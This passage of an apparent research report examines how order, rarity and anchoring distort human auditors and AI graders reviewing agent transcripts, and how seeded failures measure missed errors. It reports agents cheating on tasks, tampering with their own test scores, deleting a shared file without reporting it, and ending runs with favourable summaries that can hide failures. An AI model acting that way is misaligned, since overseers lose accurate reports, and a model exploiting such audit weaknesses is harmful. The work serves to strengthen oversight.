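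The order could also favour the developer. Freel and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that designers could put a system's accurate outputs last to hide earlier errors. Luebbers and colleagues suggest that a robot could soften the effect of a failure by prolonging the interaction afterwards. A developer who chooses which transcripts auditors see last could produce a similar effect, perhaps without meaning to. The same might happen within a single transcript, because an agent often ends its work with a summary. If the summary describes the task as a success, the last thing the auditor reads is the agent's own favourable account, even if the run went badly.

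## How earlier items change which errors an auditor notices

An error can affect a verdict only if the auditor notices it. Most of the experiments described so far concern how people weigh errors they have seen, but order can also change which outputs an auditor flags in the first place. Auditors may pay less attention after a long run of good outputs, and their standard for what counts as a failure may shift as failures become rarer. They may also judge an output against the one just before it, or stop reading before they reach the failures.

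Averaging the item scores would have removed most of the order effect in the robot-arm experiment. It would not help when earlier items change which errors an auditor notices, because the item scores would be wrong or missing. There is little direct evidence from people reading AI outputs, though researchers have found that when people rate machine translations, one item influences the score of the next. The evidence on attention and on shifting standards comes from other tasks, such as finding objects in pictures, and the argument about stopping early rests mostly on arithmetic.

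### Rare failures and fading attention

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call the share of items that contain a target the prevalence, which in an audit is the share of outputs that are failures.

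Wolfe and colleagues suggested that each correct "no target" answer encourages people to give the next one a little sooner, until they give up in less time than they usually need to find a target.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment but let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. They showed 20 young adults pictures of up to 18 everyday objects and asked them to report any tool. The table shows the share of tools participants missed.

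| Group | Tool in 50% of pictures | In 10% | In 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not correct answers | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Could correct answers, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Could correct answers, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but answered too fast, and that rarity does not raise the miss rate when people can correct themselves. The corrections clearly helped, but the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer. Although that rise was not statistically significant, the experiment was too small to rule out a real increase, since each group had ten people and each person saw only 20 tools at the lowest prevalence.

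Hasty key presses should matter less in an audit, because an auditor may spend many minutes on a transcript, while Fleck and Mitroff's participants took under three seconds per picture on average. For a similar reason, Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity explained radiologists' misses, and they cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. However, a later paper by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport security officers miss targets more often when targets are rare, and that drivers miss hazards more often when hazards are rare.

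Incomplete reading is probably the bigger danger for auditors. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies suggest that radiologists never look at the area around more than a third of the cancers they miss. An auditor who skims a 50-turn transcript may likewise never read the turn that contains the failure.

Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, splitting each picture into two parts, and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also led people to report more targets that weren't there. Becker and colleagues had more success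 with two groups of students. They gave 52 students a burst of this kind halfway through a search task, and gave another 50 known targets with feedback scattered through the whole task. Both groups found more of the real targets and false alarms stayed rare, which is encouraging for audits that use seeded failures.

These findings concern how common targets are, which is not quite the same as their order. They do not directly show that an auditor is more likely to miss a failure after 30 good outputs than at the start, but some results suggest this. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering about a quarter of a second faster just before they missed a rare tool than just before they found one. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, reports that how common disease was in one block still affected decisions in the next. Students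 also made fewer errors on their task if they encountered the cooking-video tool's weaknesses first, although fatigue could explain that.

Fleck and Mitroff, however, found no systematic difference between people who went from common targets to rare ones and people who did the reverse. Unlike the brief signals in older vigilance research, a transcript also stays on the screen, so an auditor who suspects a lapse can reread it. It is reasonable to expect auditors to miss more errors late in a clean session, but nobody knows how many more.

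If auditors miss more late failures, the order effect would favour a model whose failures come last. The opposite happened in the robot-arm experiment, where the failures were impossible to overlook and late ones did the most damage. A late failure could therefore hurt a model badly, but only if the auditor notices it.

### How rare failures are in current models

Auditors of the best current models look for errors about as rare as the targets in these experiments. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs. Cancer is only somewhat rarer in breast screening, at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

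If 0.8% of runs contain cheating and the runs are independent, the chance that 200 runs contain none is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. An auditor would need 373 runs for a 95% chance that at least one contained cheating. On average, the auditor would read 124 clean runs in a row before reaching the first one with cheating.

The problem gets worse if the auditor overlooks some of the cheating in the sample. If they miss 30% of it, as Wolfe's participants missed 30% of their rarest targets, they flag only 0.56% of runs on average, and the chance of finding nothing in 200 runs rises from 20% to about 33%. Reading more runs makes it less likely that the sample contains no cheating, but it may also make the auditor less attentive, so the two problems need different remedies.

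The 0.8% figure is an average over 25 scenarios, and the cheating may not be spread evenly among them. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average. An auditor who sampled only those 24 would find no cheating, however carefully they read. The estimates are also rough. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

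A particular kind of failure can be much rarer than failures in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity. Still, an auditor who reliably catches invented citations could be poor at catching a rarer failure such as sabotage, and a good overall detection rate (the share of failures the auditor flags) would not reveal this.

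### When the standard for a failure shifts

Rarity can also have almost the opposite effect, by making people see failures in outputs they would once have accepted. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200. By the end, these students called in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a constant mix did not change.

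Levari and colleagues found the same effect in a task much closer to an audit, in which 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Other people had already rated each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieved itching, and record their reaction when it caused itching instead. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students became more likely to reject the ambiguous ones.

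In further experiments with dots, the shift appeared even when Levari and colleagues told students that blue dots would become less common or asked them to keep their answers consistent. It also appeared when they offered $10 to the five most consistent students, although the prize seems to have made it smaller. When blue dots became more common instead, the shift reversed and students called fewer in-between dots blue. Levari and colleagues did not test warnings or prizes with the research proposals, so judgements of written work might be easier to keep steady.

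Auditors often have to judge borderline cases. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating. An auditor might call it carelessness after reading a dozen runs in which agents tampered with their own test scores, but a serious failure after reading a dozen blameless runs.

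An auditor who examines several models in turn could see large changes in prevalence. Faisal gives a cheating rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an auditor who went from that model to GPT-6.2 Astra would see a steeper drop than any of Levari's students did. The auditor might then judge the second model more strictly than if they had examined it first.

Within a single audit, the effect on the verdict depends on where the borderline transcripts appear in the sequence. Suppose a session has 10 clear failures and 20 borderline cases among 100 transcripts, and an auditor flags 30% of the borderline ones when clear failures have been common and 50% when they have been rare. The auditor would flag 6 borderline transcripts if all 20 appeared when clear failures had been common, and 10 if all 20 appeared when they had been rare.

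| Where the borderline transcripts come | Borderline transcripts flagged | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All while clear failures are common | 6 of 20 | 16% |
| Half while they are common, half while they are rare | 8 of 20 | 18% |
| All while clear failures are rare | 10 of 20 | 20% |

The percentages are invented, but the middle row holds whether the clear failures come early or late. Two auditors who read the transcripts in opposite orders could report the same failure rate and still disagree about which transcripts failed. Comparing their overall verdicts would not reveal this disagreement.

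When targets are rare, people report too few of them in one set of experiments and too many in another. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, notes that both effects are reliable and that the direction can depend on whether people are told after each answer if they were right. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Fleck and Mitroff gave none and their participants still missed more of the rare tools.

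The kind of target probably matters as well. A hammer among birds and vegetables is easy to recognise, so the main risk is that nobody looks at it. A bluish-purple dot is impossible to overlook, so the only difficulty is classifying it. Many agent transcripts have both problems. An auditor late in a clean session may therefore miss a clear failure in turn 40 and then flag a harmless oddity in the final message. The failure count could still be about right even though both item scores were wrong.

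### Judging each item against the one before

The last item an auditor read may matter more than the overall mix of items. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that professionals who had just decided one way were slightly more likely to decide the other way next, regardless of the merits of the case. NBER's summary, *The Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), gives the figures.

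| Decision-makers | Change after the opposite kind of decision became "due" |
|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one |
| Loan officers in India, paid for approvals whatever the quality of the loan | 8 points less likely to approve a loan after approving the previous one |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 points less likely to call a strike after calling one on the previous pitch |

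Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. A judge who has just approved two applicants may feel that a rejection is due. The researchers could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

The loan officers' task most resembles an audit. They reviewed files that other people had already processed, so the researchers could compare their recommendations with how the loans had performed. Their bias was much weaker when their pay depended more on accuracy. Across all three professions, the effect was stronger among less experienced people, after longer streaks, and when neighbouring cases were similar or close in time. Auditors often read many runs of the same task one after another, so they see similar cases and long streaks, though they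 may have more experience and stronger reasons to be accurate.

Research on annotators, the people who label text for AI developers, shows that the pull can go in either direction. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed labels from online workers with the equation

Yₜ = b₀ + b₁Yₜ₋₁ + b₂G

where Yₜ is a worker's score for the current item, Yₜ₋₁ is the same worker's score for the previous item, and G is a reference score, usually from experts. The constant b₀ allows for general leniency, and b₂ measures how closely the worker follows the reference. If workers judge each item on its own, b₁ is zero. A positive b₁ means that the previous score pulls the next one towards it, and a negative b₁ means that it pushes the next one away.

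Mathur and colleagues used a version of the equation for yes-or-no data on two tasks with either-or answers, and b₁ was negative on both. For the better workers, the effects were equivalent to about 4 and 14 percentage points on an evenly balanced decision. The workers behaved like the judges and loan officers, but the effect was stronger on one task.

When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, their ratings shifted slightly toward the rating they had given the previous translation. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower if it followed one that the worker had rated poor than if it followed one rated good. Each set contained 100 translations, and at least 15 people rated every set. This is the most relevant result for audits, because the workers were judging the quality of a machine's outputs.

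That gap probably overstates the effect, since it does not seem to account for chance differences in quality between the translations that followed good ones and those that followed poor ones. The equation does account for quality, and its estimate for the better workers implies a gap of only about 0.07. The effect also faded with practice. Among the better workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last third, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to people getting used to the scale.

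These experiments used online workers and translation systems from 2013, and Mathur and colleagues leave open whether experts show the same effects. If they do, then just after a failure, an auditor who marks transcripts as pass or fail might be a little too lenient, while one who rates severity on a scale might be a little too harsh.

Averaging the scores of 15 people did not remove the bias in the study by Mathur and colleagues. The gap was still 0.12 standard deviations because everyone who rated a set of translations saw it in the same order. Giving each rater a separate random order would have turned this shared bias into noise that averaging reduces. Mathur and colleagues also point out that someone could raise a translation system's score by always placing its output after a good one. An audit that compares two models by alternating their outputs in a fixed pattern could do this by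 accident, because each output from one model would follow an output from the other.

Beck et al. (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that annotators' judgements changed with the order of the items. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator, after several highly subjective texts in a row, felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is only one person's impression, but it resembles the change in standards that Levari and colleagues measured, and it shows that an annotator can notice the change as it happens.

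### Stopping before the failures appear

Auditors rarely have time to read every output, and after a run of good ones they may decide they have read enough. The order then affects their verdict by determining which outputs they see.

Take the model from the opening example, with 4 failures in 20 outputs, and suppose an auditor passes it if the first five outputs are all good. In a random order, the first output is good with a probability of 16/20. If it is, 15 of the remaining 19 are good, and so on. The chance that all five are good is

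16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16 = 0.28.

The model therefore passes in 28% of random orders. It always passes when the failures come last and never when they come first. The next table shows how the chance of passing changes with the auditor's patience. It also gives the failure rate estimated by Bayes' rule when the auditor stops, using the same uniform prior as before.

| Good outputs needed at the start for a pass | Random orders that give a pass | Passes if the failures come last? | Estimated failure rate on stopping |
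|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49% | Yes | 20% |
| 5 | 28% | Yes | 14% |
| 8 | 10% | Yes | 10% |
| 10 | 4% | Yes | 8% |

After five good outputs, 14% is a correct estimate of the failure rate given the evidence so far. An auditor who treats it as settled is making a mistake, because there is still a 5% chance that the rate is above 39%. Using Bayes' rule doesn't make up for outputs that the auditor never read.

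A looser version of the habit is much worse. Suppose the auditor notices the failures but passes the model after any five good outputs in a row, assuming the earlier failures were flukes. Only 70 of the 4,845 ways to arrange 4 failures among 20 outputs contain no such run, so the model would pass in almost 99% of random orders.

No experiment described here measured when auditors end a session. The closest evidence is that people give up sooner on each picture when targets are rare. They might also give up sooner on a whole series, but that is a guess. Auditors can also stop too soon within a single transcript. Fleck and Mitroff mention a problem radiologists call satisfaction of search, in which someone who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another. An auditor who finds a trivial mistake near the top of a transcript might score the transcript without reading far enough to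 find a serious one.

The 28% figure applies only if the order is random. If a team saves its strongest attacks for last, an auditor who stops after seeing no errors in the first items will pass a flawed model far more often.

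## Order effects in AI models used as graders

In many audits, an AI grader decides which outputs a person reads and in what order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) lists sorting documents among the common uses of AI graders, and *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* describes a grader used for screening before a human panel. If the order in which the grader reads the outputs affects its scores, it also affects the order in which the person reads them.

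### A queue sorted by suspicion

Suppose a model has produced 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real failure. A grader ranks them by how suspicious they look, and an auditor reads the top 50. The grader is good, so 15 of the 20 failures are in the top 50, mostly near the start. The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule with the same uniform prior as before, as if the transcripts were a random sample.

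| Transcripts read | Failures found so far | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 75% |
| 25 | 13 | 52% |
| 50 | 15 | 31% |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

An auditor who forgets how the grader built the queue would report a failure rate of 31%, about 15 times too high. Shuffling the 50 transcripts would not change that estimate, because the overestimate comes from which transcripts the auditor read. Their order may make it worse, since the failures come first, as they did for the trained people who underrated the insect classifier. An auditor who mainly remembers the first ten transcripts could think the failure rate is closer to 75%.

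The auditor can estimate the overall rate by also reading a random sample of the other 950. If the sample is a tenth of them and contains one failure, that failure counts as ten, and the estimate is 25 failures in 1,000, or 2.5%. This estimate is rough, because finding none would give 1.5% and finding two would give 3.5%. The sample also lets the auditor check the grader. The five failures it ranked low may all be of a kind it does not detect, and someone who reads only the top of the queue would not discover this.

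Sorting by suspicion still makes sense when one confirmed failure would settle the verdict, because it is the quickest way to find one.

### Position within a pair

A grader can build a queue by comparing transcripts two at a time, and a team can compare two versions of a model the same way. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, showed twelve graders 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, then swapped the answers and asked again. On average, the graders picked the first position in both orders 15.0% of the time and the second position in both orders 4.2% of the time. They gave the same verdict on the answers in both orders 64.8% of the time, so the remaining 16% must have changed to or from a tie.

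| Grader | Chose the first slot both times | Chose the second slot both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |

The average preference for the first answer comes mostly from weaker models, and GPT-5 slightly preferred the second. Qwen3-32B had almost no preference on average but still changed its verdict about a third of the time, so a small average bias doesn't mean a grader's verdicts are stable.

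The direction of the bias can also depend on the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of summaries. Where its choice depended on their order, it picked whichever summary came second in 273 pairs and whichever came first in 27. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the split was 794 to 1. A team therefore can't measure a grader's order bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

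The usual remedy is to show every pair in both orders. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a verdict counts if it stays the same in both orders, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. This removes any advantage an answer gets from its position, but Qwen2.5-7B would end up with ties on more than two-thirds of its comparisons. Such ties are weak evidence that the two answers are equally good.

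Ignoring position can also make a grader look less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) considers a grader that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. On the logistic curve that such analyses use, a small difference in quality changes the chance *p* of choosing an answer in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for an unbiased grader and 0.09 for this one. An analysis that leaves out position would therefore estimate the grader's sensitivity to quality at 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of its true value. A team might then discard a grader that detects quality well but favours the first answer.

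Checking a grader's accuracy alone will not reveal order effects. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that swapping two translations changed more than 30% of graders' judgements on single criteria such as fluency. Combining three criteria into an overall verdict reduced some of the noise. DeepSeek-R1's overall verdicts agreed with human ones 65.3% of the time in one order and 65.9% in the other, even though almost a quarter of those verdicts changed with the order.

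Swapping the order of answers works because a team can move an answer without altering it. It does not correct a preference for a feature of the answer itself, such as its length. Ten of the twelve graders in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer answer more often than people did, and many favoured answers from their own model family. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone cannot separate such a preference from a real difference in quality, so the team also needs some trusted labels or control over how the answers are presented.

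### Position within a long context

Teams often save money by having a grader score many items in one conversation or one prompt. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how this affects yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a piece of code is ready for production. Twelve models judged each item either alone or after a history of 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The history changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history.

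Five earlier exchanges had about the same effect as fifty. In a smaller test with two models, Temkit placed five one-sided exchanges at the start of a fifty-exchange conversation, placed them at the end, or spread them through it, and the position made no detectable difference. The content of the history affected the models, but they showed no sign of the primacy and recency effects seen in people.

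The direction of the effect is less clear than its size. Temkit concludes that history pushes models towards "no". But under the paper's formula, the negative score after a mostly negative history means fewer "no" answers. The two models whose answer probabilities Temkit measured also became more likely to answer "yes" after either kind of history.

Temkit then had three small models judge 21 items in a single conversation, so each model's earlier answers stayed in its context. When the items came in a fixed order, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. When Temkit interleaved items that deserved a "yes" with those that deserved a "no", the answers did not drift, although Temkit reports that an overall negative shift remained.

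The drift toward "no" is weaker evidence of an order effect than it looks, because a grader with no order effect would have drifted too. The fixed order ran from seven clearly good items, through seven ambiguous ones, to seven clearly bad ones, and the "no" answers reached 100% about where the bad items began. If a grader with no order effect approved every good item, half of the ambiguous ones and none of the bad ones, its "no" answers would have a rank correlation with position of about 0.94. Temkit observed 0.86 and acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the items.

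A better test compares each answer with the one the same model gives in a fresh conversation. The average difference was 0.015 in the fixed order, which could be chance, and 0.116 in the interleaved order. Shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the fixed order. Interleaving removed the trend, but on average it did not bring the answers closer to those from fresh conversations.

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) avoided this confusion by grading the same items each time and changing only which other items shared the prompt. Five small models graded 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. On two tasks, marking short answers and spotting harmful comments, regrouping the items changed 11–22% of decisions. One model marked a student's answer correct when it saw the answer alone, only partly correct in two batches, and correct again in a third. Accuracy against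 human labels barely changed, because the decisions shifted in both directions. Larger models changed 6–15% of their decisions, and on the easy task of judging star ratings the figure was under 4%.

A batch needs only a little influence to change many decisions. If half of all items pass and the batch accounts for a share *D* of the variation in the grader's underlying scores, Xie and Alanwar show that regrouping changes a fraction

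arccos(1 − *D*)/π

of the decisions. That is 4.5% when *D* is 1%, and 14.4% when *D* is 10%.

Rare flags are even less stable. Suppose a grader flags 2% of transcripts and *D* is 10%. The bounds that Xie and Alanwar give for other pass marks imply that regrouping would change only about 1.6% or 1.7% of all decisions, but roughly four in ten of the flagged transcripts would lose their flag and others would replace them. An auditor who reads only flagged transcripts would have a noticeably different session.

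A grader's verdict on one item can also make the opposite verdict more likely on the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of research proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Two other graders showed the same tendency, as did the asylum judges and loan officers. Averaging over random orders will usually still identify the best proposal, but it can misstate the gap between two groups of items, however often the team repeats the test. This effect changes the acceptance rate of borderline items much more than that of clear-cut ones, so it causes more distortion in the average of a group with many borderline items.

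The direct remedy is to grade each item in a fresh context. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items, and note that software can avoid most of the extra computation by storing the processed instructions and reusing them. Reordering a batch and taking a majority vote is a poor substitute. After nine reorderings, 52–60% of the decisions changed by batching remained changed, because each item was still graded with the same other items. Even a majority vote over 15 different random batches differed from the single-item decision in 8–18% of cases.

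It is less clear whether each criterion also needs its own call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that judging a whole rubric at once reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a small grader more lenient. But in the tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, separate calls made little difference on average and lowered agreement with people when the graders also had to explain their judgments.

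Grading each item in a fresh context also leaves in place any order effect within the item. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked seven models to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, given ten pieces of evidence. They placed one compelling piece first, fourth, seventh or tenth and kept the rest of the material the same.

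Four models, all built on Qwen3, gave the same piece of evidence more weight when it came first. The largest effect would move a belief of 50% to about 56%. Claude Opus 5 and another Qwen3-based model gave it slightly less weight when it came first, enough to move 50% to about 48%, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. These differences are small, but they could decide a borderline case. A team can shuffle independent pieces of evidence and average the results, but it can't do that with the turns of an agent's transcript.

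### Anchoring on an earlier score

Graders often work in stages, and a later one may see an earlier one's decision. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5 (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71, and the share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

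It is unclear how much of this is anchoring in the strict sense. The prompt also included an attempt number. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high score would have raised the ratings. In a more detailed test of GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 1.0 had nearly the same effect as one of 3.9. Perhaps the ratings changed mainly because the prompt indicated that the text had failed before.

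A second experiment is closer to an audit, because it used labels that people had checked. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 222 marketing messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it could not see the earlier label and 11.3% when it could. On messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. A second grader that sees the first one's answer is therefore a weak check on that answer.

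Instructions were an unreliable fix. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier result prevented the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but it did not reduce the shift in numerical scores. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that shift larger. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is safer, and the team can still compare the two scores once both graders have finished.

Hiding graders' scores from each other doesn't make their errors independent. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, when one of the five best graders was wrong, another of the five was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. Two graders that agree may therefore be making the same mistake.

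Human auditors who know that the queue runs from most to least suspicious can also estimate the grader's hidden score for each transcript from its position. A team that wants an independent human judgement has to hide the ranking as well as the score.

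## Using seeded failures and spot-checks to measure what auditors miss

An auditor who cannot see a grader's scores or ranking may still miss failures, and the auditor's flags do not show how many. A team can estimate this by placing seeded failures, which are transcripts it already knows are bad, among those that human reviewers read. If the reviewers flag three-quarters of the seeded failures, they have probably flagged roughly three-quarters of the real ones too.

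Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that no frontier AI company appears to have published such a test of its human reviewers. Their employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors miss. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

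Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of a company's agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. That would test the whole system, but it would reveal little about the reviewers. If only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a reviewer, no one will read nearly all of the seeded flaws. To measure what reviewers miss, a team has to put seeded flaws directly into their queue.

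### From software bugs to airport X-rays

Seeding began as a way to keep people alert. Schwaninger and Wales note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed the principle in 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. In 1972 Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, turned it into a way of counting software bugs. One member of a testing team planted errors in a program and another looked for them. The team then used the share of planted errors found to estimate how many real errors remained.

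Seeding a program with faults has given good estimates of the easy errors left in it but poor estimates of the hard ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) cites research showing that people tend to plant simple faults, which may explain the difference.

Airports now use seeding on a much larger scale. Software called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was a fake. According to the US Transportation Security Administration's web page *Threat Image Projection*, the purpose is to keep screeners "focused and attentive" and to evaluate each screener's performance.

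The results are useful only if someone collects them. The US government's audit office found that individual airports had not sent complete results to the national database, which limited the use of those results in training (GAO, 2016).

### Whether seeds improve detection

The best experimental evidence comes from Becker and colleagues, who showed that scattering seeds helped students find more rare targets. In a later experiment, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. The T and the O each appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. In one block, the researchers mixed 50 seeds with 150 ordinary pictures, and 80% of the seeds contained the same target letter. The table shows how often students found each target letter in the ordinary pictures.

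| Letter | Found without seeds | Found with seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Common among the seeds | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Rare among the seeds | 66.9% | 69.9% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. In another experiment, seeds did not help students find a letter that never appeared among them. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly seeded letter. If the same happens in audits, seeding invented citations would help auditors find more invented citations but would not make them more likely to notice sabotage.

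Seeds helped even students who were not told which pictures had contained a target. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because students who received it found more targets overall. But their advantage did not differ significantly between blocks with and without seeds, so they may simply have been better at the task.

There is also some evidence from real airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at those that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. But the performance data are secret in the United States, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works there.

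### Estimating how many failures auditors missed

Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, divides the number of seeds found by the number placed to measure how effective testing has been. Dividing the number of real failures found by that fraction gives an estimate of the total:

real failures = real failures found × seeds placed / seeds found.

Suppose a team places 20 seeds among 200 of a model's transcripts. The auditors find 15 of the seeds and 12 real failures. The estimate is 12 × 20/15 = 16 real failures, so the auditors probably missed 4.

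That figure is imprecise. The auditors found 15 of the 20 seeded failures, so their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. At those rates, the 12 real failures they found would imply a total of between 13 and 24. This range doesn't account for chance in which real failures they noticed, which would widen it further.

The formula also requires a count of confirmed failures, not of all flags. If 3 of the 12 flagged cases turned out to be harmless, the estimate would fall from 16 to 12. Confirming flags matters most for borderline transcripts, where an auditor's standard may drift during the session.

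The most important assumption is that seeded failures are as hard to spot as real ones. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) expresses doubt that anyone could ensure this for faults planted in an image-recognition network. Transcripts are easier to inspect than networks, but they pose a similar problem. A team can only seed failures that somebody has already noticed, so the hardest ones to spot will be missing from its collection.

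Seed scores can help identify the better airport screeners, but they can overstate how many real prohibited items screeners catch. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million seeded images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher seed scores did better on the covert tests, but overall, screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the seeds.

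Suppose auditors found 79 of 100 real failures but 90% of the seeds. The formula would give 79/0.9, or about 88 real failures, so the team would think its auditors had missed 9 when they had missed 21. Seeds are therefore better for comparing auditors, or different parts of a session, than for counting exactly how many failures remain.

Some seeds are too easy to detect because they look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a representative sample of seeded images for such flaws. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers showed 600 of these images to 83 other screeners. Threats that lined up badly with the other objects were easier to detect. About one image in six had this flaw, and the researchers estimated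 that removing it would raise the overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

The effect was small at that airport, but it could be larger in an audit. A transcript that a person has written or edited may differ from the model's own work in style, length or formatting. Auditors could then learn to recognise the seeds without getting better at recognising failures. Genuine failures from earlier runs of the same model avoid this problem, though they will still tend to be the ones that are easier to spot.

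Auditors may also recognise seeds they have seen before. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues found more seeds over the years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had become familiar with the pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of its pictures each year.

A single session contains too few seeds to rank auditors fairly. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed about 100 seeds for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. They confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

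new reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*],

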